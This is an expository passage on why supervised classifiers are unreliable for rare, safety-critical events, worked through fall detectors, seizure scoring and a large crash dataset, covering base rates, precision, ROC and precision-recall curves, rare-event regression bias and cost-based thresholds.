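# Why supervised classifiers are unreliable for rare, safety-critical events

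## What a safety alarm classifier does

A safety alarm classifier is a program that reads a stream of measurements, classifies them as either a dangerous event or anything else, and raises an alarm for dangerous events. Engineers build these programs to detect falls, vehicle crashes, failing machines, collapsing patients and, more recently, misbehaviour in AI systems. Most are supervised classifiers, which means a learning algorithm finds the rule that separates, for example, a fall from a stumble by working through examples that people have labelled. This works well for many everyday tasks, where examples are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, but examples of rare, dangerous events are scarce and mistakes can do serious harm.

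One example of a safety alarm classifier is a wearable sensor that calls for help when an older person falls. Falls kill roughly 684,000 people a year worldwide, according to the review *Accuracy of wearable devices in predicting falls in older adults*. Some of the harm comes after the impact, when a person who cannot get up stays on the floor, which clinicians call a long lie, and risks dehydration, pneumonia, hypothermia and death. Push-button alarms exist, but *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 80 percent of fallers do not or cannot press the button, which is why there is interest in a device that needs no button. According to Apple, its watch responds to a hard fall by tapping the wearer's wrist, sounding an alarm and showing an alert. If the wearer lies still for about a minute, the watch starts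 a 30-second countdown and then phones the emergency services. Apple also warns that the watch cannot detect every fall and may mistake other high-impact activity for one, which are the two kinds of error a detector like this can make.

### From signal to alarm

*Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical procedure. A sensor on the lower back measures acceleration along three axes, 100 times a second. The program combines the three readings into one magnitude, $\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2+a_z^2}$, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. It then cuts the signal into overlapping windows 27.5 seconds long, each starting one second after the last. It drops windows with no peak above 1.4 g, because they contain only small movements. It reduces each remaining window to a few summary numbers, which become the input, $x$.

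Each training window also needs a label, $y$, which is 1 if the window contains a fall and 0 if it does not. For these recordings, two experts located each impact using the reported time, the description of the fall and the shape of the signal, so the labels depend partly on judgement.

The model itself is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters. It turns a window into a score between 0 and 1. A loss function then puts a price on each score, given the label. The usual choice for two classes is the cross-entropy loss,

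$$-y\log f(x) - (1-y)\log\{1-f(x)\}.$$

If the window is a fall, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a score of 0.1. If it isn't a fall, the two losses are swapped. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all the training examples as low as the algorithm can, a procedure statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, notes that the function with the lowest expected cross-entropy is the true probability of the event given the input, which is why people read the score as a probability. However, that probability applies to the population that supplied the examples. If half the training windows are falls, the scores are estimates for a population in which half of all windows are falls.

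A classifier produces a score, and a threshold determines whether that score triggers an alarm. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) from the decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). By default, the library predicts the event whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, which is a poor rule for most uses, according to the same page. The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed event is compared with a false alarm.

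Developers test the classifier on a test set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training. They need it because a model's performance on its own training data is biased upwards, as Vieira, Bauler and colleagues explain in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025). Developers use a third group, the validation set, to make choices such as the threshold, because tuning on the test set would make the final measurement unreliable.

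All of this assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the cases the detector will process in use are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If they are, the average loss on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in use. The assumption fails if the falls in the collection look different from falls in people's homes, or make up a different share of the data. It also fails if the ordinary movements differ, for instance because the volunteers never sat down heavily in a low armchair. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets reveals none of these differences, because both sets differ from real use in the same ways. Vieira and colleagues add that independence often fails too, for instance when several records come from the same patient. Developers can deal with that by using a grouped split, which keeps all the data from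 one person or machine in the same set.

### Counting the errors

Suppose people wear the sensor for a combined 100,000 days and fall 100 times. This rate is realistic. Broadley and colleagues cite an estimate of one fall per person every three years, or about 100 falls in 100,000 days. Suppose each person also makes 30 fall-like movements a day, such as dropping onto a sofa. The detector's performance below is invented.

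| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Fall-like movement, no fall | 1,920 | 2,998,080 | 3,000,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real events that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Specificity is the share of non-events that the detector does not flag, here 99.94%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real events, here 80 of 2,000, or 4%. The detector raises 1,920 false alarms in 100,000 days, which is 0.019 per day, or about one every seven weeks for each wearer.

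Precision of 4% next to specificity of 99.94% looks like a contradiction, but it follows from how rare falls are among all movements.

Specificity is also the least reliable of the four numbers, because nobody can count the falls that did not happen. The 30 movements a day is an assumption that Broadley and colleagues found in one of the studies they reviewed. Dividing the same 100,000 days into one-minute slices instead gives 144 million non-events, which raises specificity to 99.999% without any change to the detector. A small false-alarm rate is not necessarily harmless, either. *TaFall* (2026), a paper on detecting falls with heat sensors, points out that a rate of 2% can mean dozens of needless alerts a day. With one-minute slices, it means about 29.

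False alarms per day avoids the problem, provided only days of actual wear are counted, because an unworn sensor raises no false alarms. Broadley and colleagues prefer precision because wearing the device half the time should halve true and false alarms alike, leaving precision unchanged. But precision also depends on how often the wearers fall, so a figure from a ward full of frequent fallers will be higher than the device would achieve in a healthier group. It seems safer to ask for both precision and false alarms per day of wear.

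Accuracy, the share of all cases the detector gets right, is close to useless here. The detector in the table scores 99.94%, but one that never raises an alarm would score higher, at 99.997%.

A detector is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, one in ten of the windows with a score of 0.1 should be a fall. The table allows a rough check, since it shows that 80 of the detector's 2,000 alarms were correct. If the threshold was 0.5, every alarm had a predicted probability of at least 0.5, so a calibrated detector would have been right at least 1,000 times. This detector's scores would then be far too high, though they may still rank falls above most other movements. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated.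 Dividing every probability by 100 doesn't change the ranking, but it puts even a patient at extreme risk below any sensible threshold for treatment.

### Events that have happened and events to come

The sensor in the example detects a fall after the impact, so it can shorten a long lie but cannot prevent a broken hip. *Pre-impact fall detection* starts from this limitation. Pre-impact systems try to recognise the loss of balance while the person is still falling. This gives a fraction of a second of warning, which is enough in principle to inflate a wearable airbag, according to the scoping review *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults*. Risk tools estimate the chance that a person will fall within the next year. In research on automated vehicles, *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues,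 2024) generalises this idea as "criticality", the probability that a safety-critical event will occur within a given time step from the current state.

Detection and prediction call for different evidence. When a detector reports a fall, a carer can check whether someone is on the floor. A prediction can't be checked this way when the alarm sounds. Someone has to choose how far ahead the prediction applies, and that choice changes which examples count as positives. A 10% forecast is not wrong just because nothing happens. A good warning may also lead someone to prevent the event, and the alarm is then recorded as false. The scoping review adds that pre-impact systems have to detect the start of a fall while movement is still within the normal range, so even a slightly loose threshold can produce many more alerts.

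### Slices of signal and whole events

A fall sensor scores overlapping windows of data, but its wearer notices only the alarms. If the wearer flops onto a bed and ten windows in a row exceed the threshold, the developer can count ten errors or one. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating epileptic seizure detectors, calls these methods sample-based and event-based scoring. Sample-based scoring measures how closely the detector's output matches the expert's labels moment by moment, but it does not show how many seizures the detector missed or how many false alarms it raised.

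*costream* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test of a fall detector as a set of windows cut from recordings in advance, with the fall windows positioned around a known impact. This test measures whether a classifier recognises a fall when it is given the right window. It cannot measure false alarms per hour, because the selected windows do not cover a continuous period of time. The paper instead proposes running the detector over an unbroken recording, merging detections less than 60 seconds apart into one alarm, and counting a fall as caught if an alarm overlaps the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

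Event scoring also has a loophole. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) points out that if any overlap with a real seizure counts as a detection, a detector that signals a seizure continuously catches every seizure and may register only one very long false alarm. SzCORE narrows this loophole by splitting events longer than five minutes, which would turn an hour of continuous alarm into twelve events. It also recommends reporting both event-based and sample-based scores.

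### The argument in outline

A rare safety-critical event is one that can cause serious harm and takes up so little of the record that most of the data carry almost no information about it. The second half of that definition follows Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, who find the same difficulty in driving, medical diagnosis and aerospace. An event can be rare in this sense and still be common in a population. Around 30 percent of people over 65 fall each year, yet a sensor may record one of these people for three years and capture a few seconds of falling. Liu and Feng also argue that training data for automated vehicles should include near misses, dangerous situations that ended without a crash, because a system has to learn from successful escapes as well as failures.

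The case against relying on a supervised classifier for such events has three premises:

1. Real positives are scarce. Researchers need something like 100,000 days of recording to collect 100 falls.
2. A missed event costs more than a false alarm. A false alarm on the watch costs the wearer a tap on "Cancel"; a miss can leave someone on the floor overnight.
3. The positives in the training data are often artificial. Most fall-detection studies have used staged falls, usually by young people, as Palmerini and colleagues observe.

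Good test scores are poor evidence of whether the detector will work in use, though it may still work well.

Real falls are rare, so sensitivity is hard to measure precisely. With 20 real falls in a test set, catching one more or one fewer changes sensitivity by five percentage points. Sensitivity is also the measure that matters most, because missing a fall does more harm than raising a false alarm. Staged falls cause a separate problem, because they break the assumption that training, test and real-world data all come from the same distribution. If the test falls were staged on the same mats as the training falls, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of how well the classifier detects staged falls.

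The conclusion is weaker when any of the premises fails. Positives are not always scarce. In the ovarian tumour data that Van Calster and colleagues use as their worked example, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour, which is plenty for measuring sensitivity. False alarms can also do harm. A wearable airbag that inflates when its wearer bends to tie a shoe could cause a fall, and Liu and Feng warn that too many false alarms would make automated vehicles over-cautious. The closer the harm from a false alarm is to the harm from a missed event, the less misleading it is to use a score that weighs both errors equally. Real positives are sometimes available for training as well. The European FARSEEING project has collected sensor recordings of real falls, so developers can at least train a detector and measure its sensitivity on the right kind of event. It remains uncertain whether the test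 included enough falls and whether the next wearer moves like the people in the recordings.

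## Rare in proportion and few in number: two separate problems

Falls may make up a tiny share of everything a sensor records, which is relative rarity, or there may be few recordings of falls at all, which is absolute scarcity. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone. A million recordings, 0.1% of them falls, still include 1,000 falls, while a set of 20 recordings, half of them falls, includes only ten.

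Under relative rarity, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even if the detector seldom errs. Absolute scarcity leaves the learning algorithm with too few examples to learn from. Recording for longer helps only with absolute scarcity, because it adds examples without changing the proportion of events.

*Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) uses examples to show that the number of events matters when fitting a statistical model. If events make up 2% of cases, a sample of 1,000 with 20 events is a problem, 10,000 with 200 events may be all right, and 100,000 with 2,000 events is plenty. A sample of 100,000 with only 20 events is also a problem. For someone who has to answer the alarms, the proportion of events matters as well.

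### How the base rate sets precision

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity. Out of all cases, a share $\pi\,Se$ are events that the detector catches, and a share $(1-\pi)(1-Sp)$ are non-events that set it off. Precision is the caught events divided by all the alarms, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,Se}{\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp)}.$$

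The same relation is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{Se}{1-Sp}.$$

The left side is the number of real alarms for each false one. The right side multiplies the base rate by a second factor, which measures the detector's quality. If events become ten times rarer, the detector gives about a tenth as many real alarms per false alarm. For the invented fall detector in the previous section, the second factor is 1,250, but there was only one fall per 30,000 fall-like movements, so 24 of every 25 alarms were false. For half its alarms to be real, its false positive rate (one minus specificity) would have to drop from 0.064% to about 0.0027%.

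*Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) used the same rate of 100 falls per 100,000 days to explain why so few researchers had recorded any. At that rate, one wearer would fall about once every 1,000 days. Capturing 100 falls with a battery that lasts ten days would take 10,000 separate recordings.

A recent prototype shows how that rate affects an alarm. Villa and Casilari (2025), in *The Impact of the Accelerometer Sampling Rate*, used a neural network with a waist-worn sensor. Whenever acceleration passed 2 g, the system extracted a four-second window for the network to classify. One person wore the device for seven days while walking, climbing stairs, working in an office and riding a motorcycle, and never fell. The network wrongly classified 58 of the 1,147 windows as falls, a specificity of 94.94%.

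That is about eight false alarms a day, or roughly 8,000 for each real fall if the wearer falls once every 1,000 days. Precision would be about 0.012% even if the network caught every fall. Villa and Casilari describe the rate as low and in line with most clinical trials, but few wearers are likely to consider it low.

Relative rarity explains only part of this. In the laboratory test, where a quarter of the windows were falls, the same network caught 87 of 90 staged falls and wrongly flagged one of 270 other movements, so its precision was 98.9%. At that error rate of one in 270, the 164 windows a day in daily life would have produced about 600 false alarms per fall, and precision would still have been under 0.2%. The actual number of false alarms per fall was 14 times as high because the network made more mistakes on ordinary life than on the laboratory's selection of movements. The exact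 figure is uncertain because it comes from one active wearer in one week. A frail person might set off the sensor less often and fall more often, both of which would reduce the number of false alarms per fall.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy equals $\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)\,Sp$, where $\pi$ is the proportion of movements that are falls, $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. When one movement in 30,000 is a fall, sensitivity gets one thirty-thousandth of the weight, which is why a detector that never raised an alarm scored higher in the previous section's example.

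Bagalà and colleagues ran thirteen published detection rules on 29 real falls and 1,170 one-minute windows of ordinary activity. Five had an accuracy above 95%, but their precision was between 18% and 38%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 97.6% accurate on the same data, which is higher than any of the thirteen rules.

Even a precision of 38% depends on falls being unusually common in the test data. The test had 29 falls but only seven days of ordinary activity, or about four falls per day. The rule with the highest precision caught 24 of the falls and gave 39 false alarms, or between five and six a day. For someone who falls once in 1,000 days, that rate would mean more than 5,500 false alarms per fall. Most of the recorded falls came from patients with a neurological disease that makes people fall often, so the ratio would be much better for them, though probably still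 worse than in the test.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Each threshold gives a different balance of missed events and false alarms, so developers often plot a detector's performance at every threshold as a curve. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. The area under this curve, which developers often compute as "average precision", is also 1 for a perfect detector but equals the base rate for guessing.

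The ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, because sensitivity is calculated only from events and the false positive rate only from non-events. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, showed this by simulating the same three classifiers on sets of 10,000 cases in which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. The ROC areas stayed the same, but the precision-recall areas changed drastically. At one point on the ROC curve of another simulated classifier, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99 negatives per positive. Subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall area, or dividing the area by the base rate, did not remove the effect of the base rate, because the size of that effect depends on the classifier.

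A classifier with a high area under the ROC curve can still make a useless alarm. Suppose a wearer makes 30 fall-like movements a day and will tolerate one false alarm a month. The false positive rate can then be no higher than one in 900, so every acceptable threshold lies in the leftmost 0.11% of the ROC plot. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that would give too many false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) favors a different measure because even a small false positive rate can mean many false positives when negatives are very common.

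A precision-recall curve shows those false positives, but only at the test set's base rate. If 16% of the test cases are positive, the curve gives little direct information about precision in a stream where 0.02% are. It also leaves out true negatives, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show how much ordinary activity the detector correctly left unflagged.

#### The dispute over which to prefer

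Many researchers believe that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than the area under the ROC curve whenever positives are rare. Richardson and colleagues trace this belief to a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. A recent example is *VAE-Inf* (2026), which warns that the abundant normal cases may dominate the ROC area and cites a 2015 study by Saito and Rehmsmeier in support of precision-recall.

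McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the belief is wrong. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

Their main argument is mathematical. Take the score $t$ of each real event in turn and use it as the threshold. Let $FPR(t)$ be the false positive rate at that threshold, and $P(f(x)>t)$ the share of all cases that score higher. Averaging over the real events gives

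$$\text{ROC area}=1-E[FPR(t)],$$

$$\text{precision-recall area}=1-(1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{FPR(t)}{P(f(x)>t)}\right].$$

The only difference that depends on the model is the division by $P(f(x)>t)$. This probability is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there lower the precision-recall area much more than mistakes further down. Suppose a test set contains a single fall. If an improved detector moves it from second place to first, average precision rises from 0.5 to 1. If the fall moves from place 1,001 to 1,000, average precision rises by about a millionth. The ROC area rises by the same small amount in both cases.

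McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the events are. They recommend the ROC area where missed events are harmful, as in early cancer screening, because the events most at risk of being missed have low scores. They recommend the precision-recall area where false positives are costly, as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising molecules. Van Calster and colleagues also warn against confusing class imbalance with the seriousness of errors. In their view, the precision-recall area tends to be lower because it measures something different, so the gap is not evidence that the ROC area is too high.

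McDermott and colleagues also object to the area under the precision-recall curve on grounds of fairness. In a simulation, they made 5% of one group and 1% of another positive, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall area. This mainly helped the group with the higher rate of positives, and in the more realistic version the other group's ranking got worse. On four real datasets, where the groups' rates were closer together, the effect was mild and the results mixed. If the effect carries over to fall alarms, developers who select models this way would favour frequent fallers over people who fall once every few years.

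The advice to use the ROC area when misses are harmful seems less convincing for a continuous alarm, because it assumes that a low threshold is practical. In screening it often is, since each person takes the test only occasionally. A fall sensor has to classify dozens of movements a day, and a threshold low enough to catch the softest falls might set it off all day. With a higher threshold, the sensor misses the low-scoring falls whichever measure the developer uses, and the developer can only improve the top of the ranking. Rarity is therefore a reason to prefer the precision-recall area only when it forces the threshold up, as it often does.

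As a compromise, Richardson and colleagues suggest computing the ROC area only up to a maximum false positive rate, which they set at 10%. This partial area distinguished two simulated classifiers that the full area did not, and it still didn't depend on the base rate. But for the wearer with 30 fall-like movements a day, a 10% false positive rate means three false alarms a day, so the limit would have to be about a hundred times lower.

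Greater imbalance leaves the ROC area unchanged only if the added negatives resemble those already in the test. When Richardson and colleagues added very low-scoring negatives to real data on antibodies, the ROC area rose towards its maximum while the precision-recall area stayed the same. Long recordings contain many such easy negatives because people sleep and sit still. Bagalà and colleagues found that none of their thirteen rules mistook rest for a fall, so they discarded the resting periods, which cut 10,050 windows to 1,170. Had they kept them, the specificity of their most precise rule would have been 99.6% instead of 96.7%, with the same 39 false alarms. ROC areas from different fall studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies treat rest the same way.

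When a test set contains very few positives, a classifier can score well by luck. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 100 runs of random predictions at each of many class ratios. The ROC area averaged 0.5, as expected, but upward deviations averaged as much as 0.25, so a lucky run could score about 0.75 without any skill. Chance produces deviations that large when a test set contains only one positive, because random predictions are equally likely to rank it anywhere. The problem is the small number of positives, so using a different curve doesn't solve it.

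### Fitting a model to a handful of events

Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for a yes-or-no outcome, and the effect of having few events is easiest to see there. With one input $x$, it estimates the probability of the event as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x)}},$$

where the intercept $\beta_0$ sets the general level and the slope $\beta_1$ sets how quickly the probability rises with $x$. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the observed data most probable.

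King and Zeng (2001), who wanted to predict wars, showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. Suppose a model uses the force of an impact to detect falls, and its data contain thousands of ordinary movements and five falls. The ordinary movements show fairly precisely how hard a person can sit down, but five falls give very little information about how soft a fall can be. The softest of the five is almost certainly harder than the softest possible fall, so a boundary drawn between the two groups ends up too far towards the falls, and the model gives too low a probability to a soft one.

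For the special case where the slope is known, King and Zeng derive an approximate formula for the bias of the estimated intercept. With $n$ cases and an average event probability of $\bar\pi$, it is

$$\frac{\bar\pi-0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}.$$

When events are rare, the bias is close to $-0.5$ divided by the number of events, $n\bar\pi$. This explains Allison's examples. With 20 events in 1,000 cases, the bias is about $-0.0245$, and with 20 events in 100,000 it is $-0.025$, so the extra 99,000 non-events make almost no difference. With 2,000 events in 100,000 cases, the bias is a hundred times smaller. In a balanced set of 20, the formula gives zero because both classes have the same number of examples, but ten examples are still too few to learn either class well.

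A bias of $-0.025$ lowers the odds of an event by only 2.5%, but the errors grow when the model must also estimate the slope. A second error arises because the usual calculation treats the fitted coefficients as exact. Suppose the best estimate of $\beta_0+\beta_1x$ is $-4$, which gives a probability of 1.8%, but $-3$ and $-5$ are equally plausible. Those values give probabilities of 4.7% and 0.7%, which average 2.7%. Ignoring the uncertainty therefore makes the event look a third less likely than it should.

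King and Zeng simulated both effects together. With 500 cases, of which 2.8% were events, the largest difference between the ordinary and corrected probabilities at any value of $x$ was about three percentage points. With 2,000 cases, it was one point. With 20,000 cases and an event rate of 0.15%, or about 30 events, it was still 1.8 points. The corrected estimates were closer to the truth overall. King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with many parameters, including neural networks.

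The corrections take little effort, and Allison suggests there may be a case for always using a similar one, the Firth method. But a correction can't supply missing information. When a reader asked about a study with 214 cases and two events, Allison replied that "you really can't do anything useful" with two. Allison quotes a common rule of thumb that there should be at least ten events for each coefficient.

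Non-events are much less valuable for this purpose. King and Zeng had data on 303,814 pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war, and calculated that a researcher could drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs with only a minor effect on the conclusions. They seldom see a reason to collect more than two to five times as many non-events as events. The fitted model then needs an adjustment, because the sample has far more events than the world does. If $\bar y$ is the share of events in the sample and $\tau$ the share in the population, the correct intercept is the fitted one minus

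$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right].$$

When events make up half the sample but only one in 1,000 cases in the population, the adjustment subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds, so a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.1%.

King and Zeng's approach of keeping only a small sample of non-events would be risky for designing an alarm. They wanted to estimate a few coefficients, but an alarm needs a false positive rate of perhaps one in tens of thousands. That rate depends on the most unusual ordinary movements, and a small sample of non-events will contain few of them.

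### Noisy gradients

Developers train neural networks in small steps. Each step uses a random batch of examples to compute a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. If one example in 5,000 is positive and a batch holds 256 examples, about 95% of batches contain no positives.

This is the basis of what Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. They compare a gradient computed from the whole batch with one that keeps only the contributions from safety-critical events. Suppose that the gradients of ordinary examples point in random directions and cancel out on average, and that each is as large as the gradient of a critical example. Both methods then give the right gradient on average, but the whole-batch gradient also carries the noise of the ordinary examples. Liu and Feng prove that its variance is at least $1/p$ times that of the critical-event gradient, where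 $p$ is the probability of a critical event. For events that make up one example in 1,000, that means at least 1,000 times the variance. They describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, as $-\log_{10}p$, but in terms of $p$ itself, the variance ratio grows only in proportion to $1/p$.

Both assumptions are doubtful for an alarm classifier. Liu and Feng chose them partly to simplify the theory, and expect the one about equal pushes to hold best at the start of training, when the parameters are random. They developed the idea for a system that learns to stage dangerous traffic situations and can learn almost nothing from uneventful driving. A fall detector, however, has to learn from ordinary movements when not to raise an alarm. Once the network gives an ordinary movement a score near zero, the cross-entropy loss produces almost no gradient for it,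 so much of the noise should fade as training continues. The theorem therefore seems better at explaining why training starts slowly than at showing that it must fail.

A developer who has thousands of recorded events can also put more of them into each batch, which directly reduces the noise. With only 20 events, the network would see the same 20 repeatedly. Liu and Feng write that critical objects in driving data can be outnumbered by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies cope with ratios below about a thousand to one. The imbalance grows as vehicles become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

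### Kinds of event that are missing from the data

Events with the same label can differ greatly, so even the number of positives may overstate how much a classifier can learn from them. Bagalà and colleagues collected 32 real falls, three of which they later excluded because the sensor had reached its limit. Eighteen were backward, eight forward and six sideways. Four people hit a wall or locker before the floor, four landed on a bed or sofa, and one fell against a desk. Only two falls happened outdoors, so a classifier trained on this set would have had to learn about every kind of outdoor fall from those two examples.

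Some kinds of event will be missing from the recordings. If a kind makes up a share $q$ of all events, the chance that $n$ independent recordings contain none of it is $(1-q)^n$. A kind that makes up 5% of falls has a 23% chance of being absent from 29 recordings, and a kind that makes up 1% has a 75% chance. With 200 recordings, the chance for the 1% kind is still 13%. Real collections are likely to miss more kinds than this, because their recordings are not independent. For example, nine patients supplied 30 of the 32 falls.

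The most precise of the thirteen rules mainly missed falls with a soft impact, such as forward falls and falls onto a bed or against a wall. Such falls are not unusual, since more than half of older patients' falls in acute hospitals happen at the bedside, during a transfer or while getting up, according to Bagalà and colleagues.

Loosening a rule to fit every known example doesn't solve this. For another of the thirteen rules, Bagalà and colleagues followed its designers' advice and set the threshold at 1.79 g, the weakest impact among the 29 falls. That guaranteed the rule would catch all 29, but it also flagged about 81% of the ordinary windows and would still miss any future fall with an impact below 1.79 g.

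### What 31,000 crashes can do

For most dangerous events, no larger collection of examples exists, so nobody can check how much one would help, but vehicle crashes are now an exception. *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026) released sensor recordings of 31,090 real crashes and about 158,000 other events, collected from 73,010 commercial vehicles in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Each recording contains 16 seconds of acceleration and rotation, measured 100 times a second, along with the vehicle's speed. Trained reviewers also watched the dashcam video, and three of them had to agree on each label. They counted any unintentional contact or accidental departure from the road as a crash. The other events include potholes, trailer couplings and near misses, all of which can shake a vehicle about as hard as a collision.

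Bianconcini and colleagues trained several neural networks on acceleration data alone and tested them on crashes not used in training. The best network had an average precision of about 97.5%. A simple rule based only on peak acceleration reached nearly 90%, so most of these crashes are easy to recognise.

About 16% of the events in the collection are crashes, a far higher share than on the road. For a more realistic test, the team took every harsh driving event from about 123,000 vehicles over 48 hours in February 2026. They confirmed 143 of the 735,000 events as crashes, or about one in 5,100. The best network's average precision fell by eleven or twelve points to around 86%, a small fall given how much rarer the crashes were. Since precision depends on the base rate, the fall doesn't show that crashes on the road are harder to recognise than those in the collection.

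The team also trained the networks on smaller parts of the collection, keeping the proportion of crashes the same. The table shows the results for one of the two best networks on the 735,000 field events, with its threshold set to catch 108 of the 143 crashes, a sensitivity of about 75%.

| Training data | Crashes in training (approx.) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (peak acceleration rule) | 0 | 780 | 12% |
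| 1% of the training set | 200 | 561 | 16% |
| 5% | 1,100 | 70 | 61% |
| All of it | 22,000 | 10 | 91.5% |

The proportion of crashes in training and the proportion on the road are each the same in every row. Only the amount of training data differs, and as it increases, false alarms fall from 561 to 10. The network trained on 200 crashes beat the peak acceleration rule on the ordinary test set, but on the road its average precision fell below 50%, worse than the rule's. Most of the harm from having too little data therefore didn't show up on the ordinary test set.

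The 143 crashes amount to one per 1,700 days of vehicle use, so a crash is even rarer per day than a fall, which happens about once per 1,000 days of wear. Yet the fully trained network gave about one false alarm for every eleven crashes it caught, while the fall prototype would give thousands of false alarms for every fall. Enough real data can evidently overcome extreme relative rarity, at least for an event that leaves as clear a trace as a crash.

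The most important limitation of this result is that some crashes may never have been counted. Of the 735,000 events, the team reviewed only the 1,000 that its trained models scored highest, so it would have missed any crash that those models scored low. If there were 20 such crashes, the true sensitivity would be 66% instead of 75%. The original data collection has a similar gap. A vehicle saved a recording only if its sensor registered a strong enough jolt, and reviewers then saw every event that earlier models classified as a crash but only a sample of the rest. Soft collisions are the most likely to be missing. The networks also did worse on the largest vehicles, where the noise is greater and the vehicle's mass damps the jolt of a minor collision.

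The smaller training sets also had fewer non-events, only about 800 in the 1% set. Some of the improvement may come from training on more potholes and trailer couplings, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of training on more crashes. The thresholds in the table come from the field results, but a company would have to choose one before knowing which events were crashes.

The biggest improvement came when the training set grew from 200 to about 1,100 crashes, and the two best networks were still improving slightly at 22,000. If falls followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown, a developer would want at least 1,000 real falls, which would take about a million days of wear to record. According to Villa and Casilari, the FARSEEING project recorded a little over 200 falls between 2012 and 2015. The training set that led to 561 false alarms contained about the same number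 of crashes.

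## The cost of a missed event and the choice of threshold

Ordinary training gives a missed fall and a false alarm equal weight because the cross-entropy loss is symmetrical. The default threshold of 0.5 does the same because it selects the more probable class. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that if the two errors were equally bad, and events were as rare in use as in training, always predicting "no event" would often be the right choice, which for a fall alarm would mean leaving it switched off.

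Training a classifier with a symmetrical loss produces a probability that is useful however harmful each type of error is. Whoever chooses the threshold can weigh those harms afterwards, so the symmetrical loss is not the main problem.

### From costs to a threshold

A cost table lists what each combination of decision and outcome costs:

| | Fall | No fall |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0 | $C_{\text{false}}$ |
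| No alarm | $C_{\text{miss}}$ | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the wearer has fallen. An alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and silence has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Each cost in the table is the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one, so a detected fall is assigned zero even if the fall itself did harm. For a fall sensor, $C_{\text{miss}}$ includes the hours on the floor but not a hip broken on impact. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people easily write contradictory tables by measuring different costs from different baselines. One published table for bank loans assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, though the bank's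 cash is the same after either refusal.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. The last column below shows how many times more probable the signal must be in a fall than in an ordinary movement to justify an alarm. It assumes that one fall-like movement in 30,000 is a fall, as in the earlier example.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Raise an alarm above | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
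| 1 | 50% | 30,000 times |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3,000 times |
| 100 | 0.99% | 300 times |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 30 times |

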